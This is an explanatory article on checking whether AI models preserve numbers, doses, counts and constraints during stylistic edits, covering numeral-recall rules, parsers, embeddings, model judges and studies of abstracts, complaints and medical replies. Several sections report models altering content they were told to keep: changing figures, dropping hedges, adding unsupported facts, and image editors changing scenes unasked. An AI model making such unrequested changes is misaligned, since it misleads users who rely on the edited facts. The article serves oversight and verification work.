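# Do generative models keep numbers, counts and dimensions intact when asked to change only the style?

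## What a stylistic edit should leave unchanged

A stylistic edit changes the wording, tone, look or format of a document or picture but not its content. People now hand much of this work to generative models, which learn from large collections of text or images and produce new text or images on request. A nurse might ask a chatbot to make a patient leaflet friendlier, or an architect might ask an image model to turn a drawing of a house into a watercolour. Neither is likely to say that the dose in the leaflet and the number of windows in the house should stay the same.

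Requests to rework existing text are common. A 2025 study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations found that writing was the most common work task on consumer plans, according to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that about two-thirds of the writing requests concerned text the user had supplied. That share includes critiques and translations, so it overstates how many requests were purely stylistic.

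Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards* require human editors to make every change without altering the intended meaning or introducing errors, and they list errors of fact first. To hold a model to the same rule, someone has to decide which parts of a text are meaning and which are style.

### Style and content

Charts are the clearest case because software draws them from a structured description, called a specification. In *Charts Are Not Images*, which introduced the FigEdit benchmark for chart editing, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) write this specification as a pair, σ = (C, S). The content C consists of the dataset, the chart type and the mapping from variables to bars, lines or points. The style S covers the palette, fonts, gridlines, legend layout, spacing and margins. A renderer R then draws the image, I = R(σ).

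On this account, a stylistic edit replaces the style S and leaves the content C unchanged. Li and colleagues also define style transfer, in which a chart takes on the look of another chart. They require the content to match exactly but the style to match only approximately. That seems right, because a slightly wrong bar can mislead readers and so do more harm than a slightly wrong shade of blue.

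A chart's palette is style, but which colour stands for which category is part of the content. If blue stands for France and red for Spain, an edit that swaps the two colours in the plot but leaves the old legend in place will lead readers to attribute each country's data to the other.

Photographs have no specification to check, but researchers draw a similar line for them. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that edit pictures on written instructions, lists style transfer and tone transformation (colour, lighting, weather, season) as operations on the whole image. It lists changes of count and of object size as separate tasks. A request to turn a picture of a room into a watercolour does not include adding a fourth chair, which the user would have to ask for separately.

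Prose is harder because the same words carry both style and content. Changing "at least 40 patients" to "about 40 patients" might look like a change of tone, but it removes the lower bound. Rewriting "the treatment cut deaths from 4 to 2 per thousand" as "the treatment halved deaths" makes the sentence livelier and keeps it true, but readers can no longer tell how rare the deaths were.

### Invariants

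An invariant is a property of the source that a correct edit must leave unchanged. Write x for the source, edit(x) for the model's output, and f for a function that reads the property off a document or picture. The edit preserves the invariant when

f(edit(x)) = f(x).

For the leaflet, f might return the dose. For the house, it might return the number of windows. Most of the facts at issue in a stylistic edit fall under four headings:

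- Values are quantities that the source states, such as a dose of 5 mg.
- Counts are numbers of things, whether or not the source states them, such as the twelve windows in a drawing of a façade.
- Dimensions are sizes and proportions, such as a door one quarter as wide as its wall. In pictures the proportion usually matters more than the length, because enlarging the whole picture changes every length in it and distorts nothing.
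- Constraints are limits and conditions, such as "no more than 300 words". An edit that turns this into "around 300 words" keeps the number and loses the limit.

The function f should return the quantity regardless of how it is written, so 0.37 and 37% count as the same value, as do 200 g and 0.2 kg. A correct edit may exchange these equivalent forms unless the instruction rules that out. Human editors also convert measurements, which Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* lists among the tasks that copy editing may involve.

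Rounding is a different matter. Five miles is 8.04672 kilometres, and "8 km" will do for a country walk but perhaps not for a property boundary. Whoever writes the check has to choose a tolerance, and the choice depends on what the number is for. (Finding the numbers in running text is a separate problem with its own traps.)

The equation also fails to catch a model that makes no edit, because the untouched source satisfies every invariant. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on 1,053 edits from MagicBrush, a collection of photographs with written instructions and a target image for each. The paper measures similarity to the target using features from a vision model, where 1 means identical. Outputs from the editor Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.67 on average, while the original photographs scored 0.87. The originals scored higher because most of each picture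 was supposed to stay the same.

Software tests often have the opposite weakness, in that they confirm the requested change and ignore everything else. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited two benchmarks in which a model edits existing code on instruction. In one of them, EDIT-Bench, they looked closely at 39 problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines, and 59% of those test suites would have missed changes outside the requested edit. One problem concerned dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. Its tests counted the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, also change the size of the network's filters, and still pass. A full check of an edit therefore has to establish both that the requested change happened and that everything else stayed the same, and invariants cover only the second.

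### How much freedom a request gives

Whether a missing number is an error depends on what the user asked for. Editors Canada distinguishes proofreading, copy editing, stylistic editing, structural editing and rewriting, which give the editor roughly increasing freedom to change the text. Chatbot users seldom use these terms. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024), which announced a writing workspace for ChatGPT, lists shortcuts to add a final polish, adjust the length and change the reading level, from kindergarten to graduate school. These three shortcuts are far apart on the scale below, which runs from the least freedom to the most.

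| Request | Changes it permits | What may happen to a figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the grammar" | Spelling, punctuation, agreement | Nothing |
| "Put this in our house style" | Consistent units, headings and citations | It may take an equivalent form |
| "Make this more formal" | New wording and sentence structure | It may take an equivalent form or move to another sentence |
| "Make this shorter" | Cuts to minor detail | It may disappear if little depends on it |
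| "Summarise this" | Heavy cuts | It may disappear, or appear in rounded form |
| "Rewrite this for a general reader" | Cuts, a new order, added explanation | It may disappear, or 34% may become "about one in three" |

Requests to shorten, summarise or simplify permit some loss of detail, so the equation above is too strict for them. Instead, the figures in the edited version should form a subset of those in the source, f(edit(x)) ⊆ f(x), where f returns the set of all figures in a text. The model may leave out a dose, but it may not change 5 mg to 50 mg. Even this condition is sometimes too strict, because a good summary may round a figure or add two figures together. Some omissions are still errors when the request allows cuts, such as dropping the maximum daily dose from a simplified leaflet.

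Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, include a small example of how much the instruction matters. They gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, the same passage with several requests. In the passage, a narrator struggles against restraints. When asked to rephrase it, the model kept the leather straps, the wrists and legs, and the wooden chair, but when asked to make it concise, it no longer mentioned the wrists and legs or said that the straps were leather and the chair wooden.

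Sourati and colleagues measured how well all their rewrites preserved meaning by using embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. This is good evidence that the rewrites stayed on the subject but weak evidence that any given fact stayed the same, because changing one digit in a long passage may hardly move the score.

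### Regeneration and patch edits

A model can make an edit in two ways. Regeneration produces the whole text or image from scratch, including the parts that should not change. A patch edit changes only named parts of a file.

A language model can alter parts of a text that should stay the same, because it has to generate them again. It writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the instruction, the source and what it has written so far. When it reaches the "5 mg" dose in the leaflet, it generates the characters again rather than moving them across from the old document. They usually come out right, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

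Image models have a further source of error. Zang and colleagues describe the mechanism of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller numerical code, z₀. The diffusion process then mixes that code with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

As α_t falls towards zero, less of the picture remains and more of the code is noise. A network trained to predict the noise removes it step by step, guided by the text instruction, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The decoder produces every pixel of the output, so even the parts that nobody asked to change are reconstructions. *VeloEdit* (2026) attributes drift in supposedly preserved regions to reconstruction errors in the denoising.

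The results can look plausible. In the opening examples of *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an editing model beautified a person and moved an elephant, although neither change was in the instructions. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on the MagicBrush photographs by comparing each output with its source outside the area to be edited. After a single edit, the match was only 12.1 decibels on a standard scale of pixel fidelity, which corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the full brightness range. At a higher resolution, better suited to the editing model, a smaller test gave 22.3 decibels, or an error of about 8%. Pixel measures exaggerate the damage in one respect, because a slight shift of the whole scene alters almost every pixel without changing any counts.

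Marking the area to edit does not always protect the rest of the image. A reply in the forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api* explains that OpenAI's older model gpt-image-1 used the mask only as guidance and still redrew the whole picture. Jiang and colleagues solved this outside the model with the image equivalent of a patch edit. They pasted the edited region back into the original photograph, so every pixel beyond the permitted area stayed identical to the source.

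For text and code, patch edits are an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documents a tool that lets the model propose lines to remove and add, which a separate program then applies to the file. OpenAI recommends steering the model towards small, targeted edits and away from huge rewrites. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes a command that replaces one string with another, so a dose outside the replaced string cannot change. The old string must match the file exactly, including spaces.

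Limiting an edit to one part of a work protects the rest, but stylistic edits often apply to the whole work. Correcting one paragraph of a leaflet leaves the others alone, whereas making the whole leaflet friendlier means rewriting nearly every sentence, including the one with the dose. Turning a photograph into a watercolour changes the whole image, so a mask can't protect any of it. In 2024, OpenAI trained the model behind canvas to make targeted edits when the user had selected text and to favour rewrites otherwise, so a general request for a new tone would tend to make it regenerate the text. Charts avoid this problem when their specification is available, because a program can change the style (S), leave the content (C) as it is and redraw the chart.

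### Checking without a correct answer

Thousands of friendly versions of the leaflet would be acceptable, so there is no single correct one to compare the output with. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is right, and many programs have no practical one.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing a program whose output is hard to verify by running it again on a related input and checking a relation that must hold between the results. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network whose links run both ways. Suppose it gives 34 as the distance from c to a, which is hard to verify in a large network. The distance from a to c must also be 34, and if the path passes through b, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. In their example, these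 extra runs together exposed a fault without the tester needing to know the true distance.

Metamorphic testing suits language models because it doesn't need labelled answers. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 metamorphic relations to three models in about 560,000 tests.

Checking an invariant rests on the same idea as metamorphic testing, but it compares the input and output of a single run, as in f(edit(x)) = f(x). The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a metamorphic relation as one that links two or more runs of a program. Adding a second run therefore makes the check a metamorphic test in the strict sense. For example, if a tester changes the dose in the source from 5 mg to 7 mg and asks for the same edit, the new leaflet should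 have 7 mg where the old one had 5 mg.

Chen and colleagues also noted that an output is wrong if a sound automatic checker rejects it, but an output the checker accepts may still contain errors it does not cover. The same limit applies here, since a leaflet can contain every dose from the source and still attach two of them to the wrong drugs.

Such checks take little effort, so they are relevant to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully assess themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

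Partial evidence can be useful when an output is hard to judge in full. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's performance from weak human judgements on tasks that no single expert could mark in full. A check on numbers gives even weaker evidence, since it can show that a report's figures match its source but not whether the argument built on them is sound. The first question is therefore whether generative models keep values, counts, dimensions and constraints intact when asked to change only the style. If a simple check can settle that, the second is how much we can infer from the result about the parts of the output that are hard to judge.

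## How to check that the numbers in a text survived

The easiest way to check whether a rewrite kept the source's numbers is to list the numbers in both texts and compare the lists.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026), Nakajima and Mizuno give a compact rule for checking whether the numbers in a text survived a rewrite. To test software that detects AI-written text, they had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and they used the rule to check whether the rewrites kept the original content.

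### Extract, normalise, compare, report

The program starts by extracting numerals, meaning numbers written in digits. A numeral may contain commas between the thousands and a decimal part, and it may end in a percent sign. It may not begin straight after a letter or another digit, which keeps out the 2 in "CO2". In the notation programmers use for text patterns, the whole rule fits on one line:

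`(?<![A-Za-z0-9])(?:\d{1,3}(?:,\d{3})+|\d+)(?:\.\d+)?%?`

Nakajima and Mizuno give the example "CO2 levels rose by 3.5% across 1,200 sites in 2020", for which the program returns {3.5%, 1200, 2020}.

The program normalises numerals, removing the comma from 1,200 so that it matches 1200. Before extracting any numbers, Nakajima and Mizuno also standardised the typography of both texts, for example by turning minus signs into hyphens and superscripts into ordinary digits. As a result, 10¹⁶ becomes 1016. This does no harm if both texts use superscripts, but if the rewrite has "10 to the power 16", the program extracts 10 and 16 and counts the original's 1016 as lost.

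The program then compares the two sets. Write S for the numerals in the source and E for those in the edited text. Numeral recall is the share of the source's numerals that reappear in the edited text, and numeral precision is the share of the edited text's numerals that were in the source:

recall = |S ∩ E| / |S|  precision = |S ∩ E| / |E|

Nakajima and Mizuno measured only recall, which falls when numbers disappear. They did not measure precision, which falls when new numbers appear, so an invented figure would not have lowered their scores. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) describes a check that runs in both directions. Every number in the typeset version of a paper must appear character for character in the verified source, and every headline result in the source must appear in the typeset version.

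Here is an invented example:

- Before: "The clinic treated 1,240 patients in 2019. Of these, 18% missed a follow-up visit and 12 came back within 30 days."
- After: "In 2019 our clinic looked after 1240 patients. We found that 18% of them missed a follow-up visit, while twelve returned within 14 days."

The source contains the numerals S = {1240, 2019, 18%, 12, 30} and the edited text contains E = {2019, 1240, 18%, 14}. The sets share three numerals, so recall is 3/5 = 0.6 and precision is 3/4 = 0.75.

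Those two scores don't show what went wrong, so a useful report also lists the mismatches. Here, 12 and 30 are missing, and 14 is new. Checking them against the text shows that 12 was written as "twelve", which is harmless, and that 30 days became 14. If the program also converted number words into digits, both scores would be 0.8 and the real error would be the only mismatch left.

Average recall over many documents is also easy to misread. Nakajima and Mizuno set recall to 1 when a source contains no numerals, and about a third of their abstracts contained none. If a model kept only half the numerals in each of the other abstracts, its average recall would still be about 0.66. The abstracts with numerals had a median of two different ones, so losing one often halves an abstract's score.

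### What the simple rule gets wrong

The rule compares strings of characters, but readers care about quantities and what they refer to. The rule can therefore reject an edit that preserves both or accept one that changes either, as these invented edits show.

| Source | Edited text | Recall | Precision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a share of 0.37 | a share of 37% | 0 | 0 | Nothing, because the forms are equivalent |
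| 5 mg at breakfast and 5 mg at bedtime | 5 mg at breakfast | 1 | 1 | The bedtime dose disappeared |
| 5 mg of drug A and 50 mg of drug B | 50 mg of drug A and 5 mg of drug B | 1 | 1 | The doses changed places |
| 5 mg | 5 g | 1 | 1 | The dose rose a thousandfold |
| a change of −4 points | a change of 4 points | 1 | 1 | A fall became a rise |

A person can quickly clear false alarms like the one for 0.37. "12 percent" and "12%" also fail to match, because the rule treats the percent sign as part of the numeral. One of the PNAS rewrites changed "200 mA/cm2" to "200 mA cm⁻²", which is the same unit. After the tidying step, the exponent follows a hyphen instead of a letter, so the rule would extract an extra 2 from the rewrite.

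Comparing values instead of characters removes many of these false alarms. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, built a checker that does this to audit "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human-written. The checker reads number words as well as digits, and it accepts $1.9 billion for 1,900 million and 3.5 percent for 3-1/2 percent. OpenAI's Codex, an AI system that had not written the checker, audited 20 pairs of texts in which the checker had flagged 31 changes to numbers, names and quotations. Codex agreed with 26 of the flags and found two changes that the checker had missed. Two of the five disputed flags concerned exact conversions, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years". No human repeated the audit, so these figures are provisional.

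*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a more tolerant check. A language model extracts solar-cell measurements from papers, and a program then looks for each value in the original. If the model extracts an efficiency of 21.3%, the program accepts 21.30, 21% or 0.213, and for 0.548 volts it accepts 548, the same voltage in millivolts. This avoids rejecting correct values that are written differently in the paper, but it would also accept 21.3% when the paper gave only 21%.

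Counting how often each numeral occurs only partly solves the problem of merged duplicates. It would catch the loss of the bedtime dose, because the rewrite would contain one 5 instead of two. But it would also flag a correct rewrite that shortens the same sentence to "5 mg twice a day", which has only one 5 as well.

A checker can also pass a lost number because the same number appears elsewhere in the text. In one rewrite that Wang and colleagues examined, the advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" became "take it easy the day before". Their checker passed the 2 because "a second ride" appeared elsewhere in the text. In another, "30–40%" became "30–50%", and the checker matched the missing 40 to "40 miles". Longer documents will have more of these accidental matches.

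Combining numeral recall with other measures in one score can also hide lost numbers. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes a gate that accepts or rejects each edit a model proposes. The gate's score is a weighted average of recall for named entities (weight 0.45), numbers (0.35) and keywords (0.20).

An edit can pass with a score of 0.72. Keeping every entity and keyword contributes 0.65, so an edit that does this can pass with a number recall of 0.2, meaning that four fifths of the numbers are lost. All three terms measure recall, so invented numbers don't lower the score. The paper describes its thresholds as parameters, not validated constants, and they are far too loose for a document that contains doses.

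### Parsing a document into fields

Comparing lists of numerals cannot detect that two doses have been swapped, because extraction separates each number from its drug. A stricter method keeps them together by using a parser, a program that converts the document into named fields, and then comparing the fields.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, did this on a large scale. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, tests how well language models edit documents in 52 professional domains, from accounting to music notation, and has a parser for each. The recipe parser divides a recipe into ingredients (each with a name, a quantity and a unit), steps and tips. A similarity function compares each part with the original and combines the results:

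score = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients does not. The PNAS rule would count both changes to the butter as the loss of the numeral 200. If an edit swapped the quantities of butter and sugar, the set of numerals would stay the same but two fields would differ.

The weighted total can still be misleading. A recipe with every ingredient wrong but its steps and tips intact would score 0.6, which might suggest a mediocre edit even though the recipe is useless. Anyone deciding whether to use the document should look at the fields that differ.

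Most of the effort in making a parser goes into building and testing it. Laban and colleagues used existing software libraries where they could, such as those for chess games and calendar files. They then deleted parts of each document to check that the score fell far enough. If a document had lost K of its N blocks, its score had to be no more than 1 − K/N, which is 0.75 for a document that had lost 3 of 12. They also had two models make real edits, five times each, and investigated the very low scores. Some came from bad edits, but others came from correct edits that the parser had rejected over small formatting differences. In those cases, they changed the software and reran the tests.

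A parser also misses any error outside its fields, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge. If the recipe parser had no field for oven temperature, only the comparison of steps could catch a change from 180 °C to 280 °C. The method suits recipes, ledgers and calendars because they have a regular layout, whereas a patient leaflet in ordinary prose might give the same dose in a table, a sentence or a warning.

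For prose, a language model can extract the numbers and ordinary code can compare them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that looks for numerical errors in scientific papers this way, such as a table column that doesn't add up to its printed total. Two extractors list the numerical statements in the paper, each with the passage it came from, and a program keeps only those on which the two lists agree. Another agent then reads each passage, without being shown the extracted number, and reports the number printed there. Fixed code does the arithmetic only after this check.

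The same division of labour would work for the leaflet. Models could extract each drug with its dose and timing from both versions, and a program could compare the results. The models could still extract something wrongly, but those errors would be easier to trace than an error in a model's overall verdict, because every extracted dose would come with the passage it was taken from.

### Similarity scores

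A general measure of similarity takes less effort to use than a parser. The usual choice is embedding similarity, which Sourati and colleagues used on their rewrites.

Embedding similarity does not reliably show whether the numbers in a text survived a rewrite. Nakajima and Mizuno calculated it between every abstract and its rewrites. The averages for the 23 models ranged from 0.899 to 0.946, compared with 0.109 for pairs of unrelated abstracts, even though every model had lost some of the numerals.

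Deng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested the weakness more directly. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. One question asked who owned over 15% of a company, and the answers said that an investor held 20% or 5%. A useful embedding should place the question closer to the correct answer. Across 13 embedding models and many ways of writing the numbers, this happened 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did best on short decimals such as 0.8, at about 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

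This test is more demanding than a before-and-after check, because the embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, not just that 20 differs from 5. Even so, the result helps explain why the PNAS similarities stayed high while numerals disappeared.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model used to judge whether an edit was correct. It can read units, number words and context, so it should catch swapped doses that comparing lists of numerals would miss, though it may not do so reliably.

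Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities*, asked older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 whether a number in a passage was wrong. The models were less accurate than people and more often flagged correct numbers as errors. However, they had no source to consult and had to rely on general knowledge and the rest of the passage. Checking an edit is easier because the judge can compare its numbers with those in the original.

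*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested whether models notice when a number contradicts the evidence. The models received a claim and a text that settled it, and had to say whether the claim was true. Aarnes and Setty then altered the numbers in true claims so that the evidence contradicted them. GPT-5.4 Pro failed to reject 10% of these false claims when a number was replaced at random, and 14% when the new number also switched between digits and words, so that "3.5%" became "six percent".

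GPT-5.4 Pro did much worse on claims with an inverted value, such as a number made negative. It rejected only 39% of them, though the test had only about 50. It rejected just 17% of claims in which a row of # signs hid the number. That result is weaker evidence about arithmetic, since a claim with a hidden number is arguably unverifiable rather than false. The model also rejected about a fifth of the true claims in their original form, so it would raise false alarms. *NumPert* (2025) had already found sharp drops in accuracy after controlled changes to numbers. The models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.4 may do better.

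Training helps a great deal. Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, on claims with altered numbers, and it then rejected about 98% of the false claims while accepting 93% of the original true ones. However, the training data contained the same kinds of alteration as the test. When they left out switches between digits and words during training, the model's accuracy on those claims fell to 62%. A specialised judge may therefore be very good at catching the kinds of error it was trained on but mediocre at catching others.

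Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge 9,851 whole documents that models had edited and then tried to restore, rating how closely each matched its original. They compared these ratings with the parser-based scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the documents in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.634 for all the documents and 0.474 for the harder cases, in which the two versions differed in length by no more than a fifth, so large omissions could not reveal the damage.

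Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for. For the harder cases this share is about 22%, which is the basis for the paper's statement that generic measures, including the GPT 5.4 judge, captured at most 25% of the variance. Across all the documents, the judge accounted for about 40%. The comparison treats the parser's score as correct, so part of the disagreement may come from scoring choices such as giving tips 20% of a recipe's score.

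The direction of the errors matters more than the exact percentage. Judges and embeddings tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked like the originals. Measures of shared wording scored harmless rephrasing too low, so they are a bad fit for stylistic edits, which are meant to change the wording.

### What the checks cost

Laban and colleagues also worked out what each general measure cost on their documents, most of which ran to a few pages.

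| Method | Cost per 1,000 comparisons | Main weakness for numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing numerals | No model fees | Misses changed units and swapped figures |
| Field parser | No model fees once someone has built it | Misses anything outside its fields |
| Shared wording (ROUGE-L, Levenshtein ratio) | No model fees | Penalises harmless rephrasing |
| Embeddings | Free on one's own computer; $0.16 or $1.04 from OpenAI | Barely registers a changed figure |
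| GPT 5 Nano as judge | $1.26 | Agrees with the parsers less than GPT 5.4 does |
| GPT 5.4 as judge | $4 to $5 | Overrates documents that look intact |

Laban and colleagues rejected the GPT 5.4 judge partly because using it throughout would have roughly doubled the budget of a very large experiment. Checking one leaflet with it costs about half a cent, so the better reason to start with a rule is that it lists the numbers that differ and gives the same answer every time. Rules are also cheap enough to run on every text. Wang and colleagues spent about 65 cents on their entire study, which covered 731 rewrites and included running a humanizer and several AI-text detectors.

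The methods also work well in sequence. A numeral comparison can go first, and a person or a model judge can then check each mismatch. If a swapped figure could hurt someone, the document also needs a field-by-field comparison, even when every numeral matches.

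## What one rewrite does to the numbers in a text

How many numbers a model keeps in a single rewrite depends heavily on the instruction. When Nakajima and Mizuno had models reduce scientific abstracts to key points and expand them again, the average abstract that contained numerals lost 14% to 37% of them, depending on the model. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told an older model to restyle consumer complaints without changing any facts, and a dollar amount differed in only 0.3% of the rewrites.

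The first of those percentages is a share of numerals, and the second is a share of documents. Neither experiment tested an everyday request such as "polish this", and both checked the numbers mainly to confirm that the rewrites suited another purpose. Two studies of medical text cover a wider range of facts, including doses, ages and test results.

### Rebuilding an abstract from its key points

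Nakajima and Mizuno gave each of their 23 models two instructions. The first asked for the abstract as a list of bullet points. The second asked the model to expand the list into a new abstract of no more than 250 words that would explain the main contributions to a general reader. The second instruction included the list but not the original abstract, so the model could only guess at any number the first step had dropped. Neither instruction told the model to keep the numbers. This procedure is closer to summarising a text and rewriting it from the summary than to a stylistic edit, and it probably loses more than a request to change the tone would.

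Average numeral recall ranged from 0.748 for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from April 2025, to 0.904 for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026. These averages include the 1,293 abstracts (32.3%) without numerals, which automatically score 1. To remove them, write r for the average recall among the abstracts that do contain numerals:

reported average = 0.323 × 1 + 0.677 × r

For Llama 4 Maverick, r = (0.748 − 0.323) / 0.677 ≈ 0.63. For Muse-Glimmer, r = (0.904 − 0.323) / 0.677 ≈ 0.86.

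The medians need the same correction. Every model had a median recall of 1, so at least half of its rewrites kept every numeral. But abstracts without numerals account for 32.3 percentage points of that half. The other 17.7 points must come from the 67.7% of abstracts that have numerals, so the median guarantees a perfect result for only about a quarter of those (17.7 / 67.7 ≈ 0.26). The true share could be much higher.

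Some of the numerals counted as missing were only changed to an equivalent form, which exact matching does not recognize. An instruction to write for a general reader encourages such changes. Nakajima and Mizuno did not separate these cases from real omissions, so 0.63 and 0.86 probably understate how many quantities survived.

Shortening the text explains only part of the loss. Llama 4 Maverick, which kept the fewest numerals, also wrote the shortest rewrites, at 90% of the original length on average. Across all 23 models, though, 63.7% of the rewrites were longer than the originals, and many of these still lost details.

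To find out what else had changed, Nakajima and a research assistant each read 80 rewrites beside the originals, half by GPT-5 and half by Llama 4 Maverick, without knowing which model had written which. They noted any pattern that kept recurring, and their combined notes gave 11 patterns. Six of these bear on content:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing details | The name of a method, "Amino acid-coded mass tagging", disappeared |
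| Removed hedges | The word "weakly", which described a reported increase, disappeared |
| Added or altered content | A finding about Eurasians became one about "Europeans and East Asians" |
| Added background | The hippocampus became "a brain region critical for learning and memory" |
| Added significance | A new closing clause said that the work shed light on human migration |
| Changed notation | "π → π*" became "pi to pi*" |

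Both readers independently noticed the missing details and the changed notation. Only one noticed the removed hedges, but these matter most for a numerical check. If a treatment "weakly" increased survival by 3%, a rewrite without "weakly" keeps the 3% but makes a stronger claim. The readers looked for habits and did not count errors, so their list can't show how often these changes happened.

### Restyling complaints without changing the facts

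Priest tested whether automated systems offer people different remedies depending on how they write. This required many versions of the same complaint with identical facts. Priest used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to rewrite complaints from a public US database in 36 styles, one for each combination of age, place, education and social status. Priest told it to change only vocabulary, sentence structure, tone and communication style, and not to change "any facts, amounts, dates, names, or allegations".

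Priest then audited all 36 versions of 40 complaints, or 1,440 rewrites. A program compared the dollar amounts and years in each rewrite with those in the original. Dollar amounts differed in 0.3% of the rewrites and years in 1.0%. These rates are low for such an old model, but the material was also fairly easy. A complaint that mentions no dollar amount passes automatically, and the published complaints often have placeholders such as "XXXX" in place of personal details, which leaves fewer dates to get wrong.

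Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, also compared each rewrite with its original and listed every factual difference. They had to mark a difference as a material change if it could reasonably lead a careful complaints handler to decide the case differently. Claude Opus 5.5 found a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Even the lower figure is 11 times the rate of changed dollar amounts. Most of the flagged changes concerned amounts, certainty, responsibility, or events and organisations.

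The judges often flagged amounts even though few dollar figures differed. This may be because a rewrite can keep "$35" but change what the $35 was for, or how many times the bank charged it.

#### How far to trust the two judges

Priest tested the judges on complaints in which GPT-4o-mini had deliberately changed the facts. Some edits added a documented bank error with a specific loss, while others turned the problem into the customer's own mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 99% of these edits and GPT-5.2 caught 98%, well above the 80% minimum Priest had set in advance. The changes were blatant, so the test doesn't show how well the judges catch subtle changes or how often they flag harmless ones.

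On the ordinary rewrites, the judges agreed 84.5% of the time. That sounds high, but both of them passed most rewrites, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p with the agreement c expected by chance, and it is 0 when the judges do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Priest reports a kappa of 0.16, which implies that the judges would have agreed on about 82% of the rewrites by chance alone, so their actual agreement was only slightly better than chance.

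The flags show the same weakness. Both judges flagged the same 1.8% of rewrites, and at least one of them flagged 13.2%. GPT-5.2 confirmed about half of the material changes that Claude Opus 5.5 flagged, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed only about 15% of those that GPT-5.2 flagged. Priest warns against treating 1.8% and 13.2% as bounds on the true rate, since the judges may have missed some changes and wrongly flagged others. No person marked the same rewrites, so the true rate remains unknown.

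The figures come from only 40 complaints, so they also have a lot of sampling error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 6.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 17.8% for GPT-5.2.

#### A plainer style changed fewer facts

The same judges checked 150 texts that GPT-4o-mini had put into a standard style, such as plain and polite English. At least one judge flagged 6.5% of them, and both flagged 0.2%. The 6.5% rate is about half the rate for the 36 personal styles, although the confidence intervals overlap (2.4% to 11.1%, against 7.4% to 20.0%).

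The drop has two plausible explanations. Neutral English requires less invention than an imitation of, say, a young rural writer with little education. The instructions were also stricter, telling the model to preserve the "strength and certainty" of every claim as well as the facts. Priest's design can't separate the two effects, but adding such an instruction to a prompt takes almost no effort.

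### What survives in medical messages

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) found larger losses with a looser instruction in *From Generation to Collaboration*. They took 163 replies, averaging 66 words, that doctors had sent to patients after prostate cancer surgery, and asked four models to make each reply more empathetic "while preserving its original meaning and writing style". The instruction did not mention numbers or forbid additions.

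To check the results, Gemini 2.5 Flash split each reply into separate medical facts, such as "PSA is 4.2" (PSA is a blood protein that doctors measure to monitor prostate cancer). It found 934 facts in the originals and checked whether each one appeared in the edited reply. It then checked whether each fact in the edited reply appeared in the original. The first check corresponds to recall and the second to precision, with facts in place of numerals.

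| Editing model | Original facts kept | Share kept | Facts in the edited replies | Facts with no support in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 91.5% | 1,194 | 113 |
| Qwen3-14B | 744 | 79.7% | 1,429 | 355 |
| Llama 3.1 | 743 | 79.6% | 1,230 | 260 |
| Mistral 7B | 732 | 78.4% | 1,373 | 320 |

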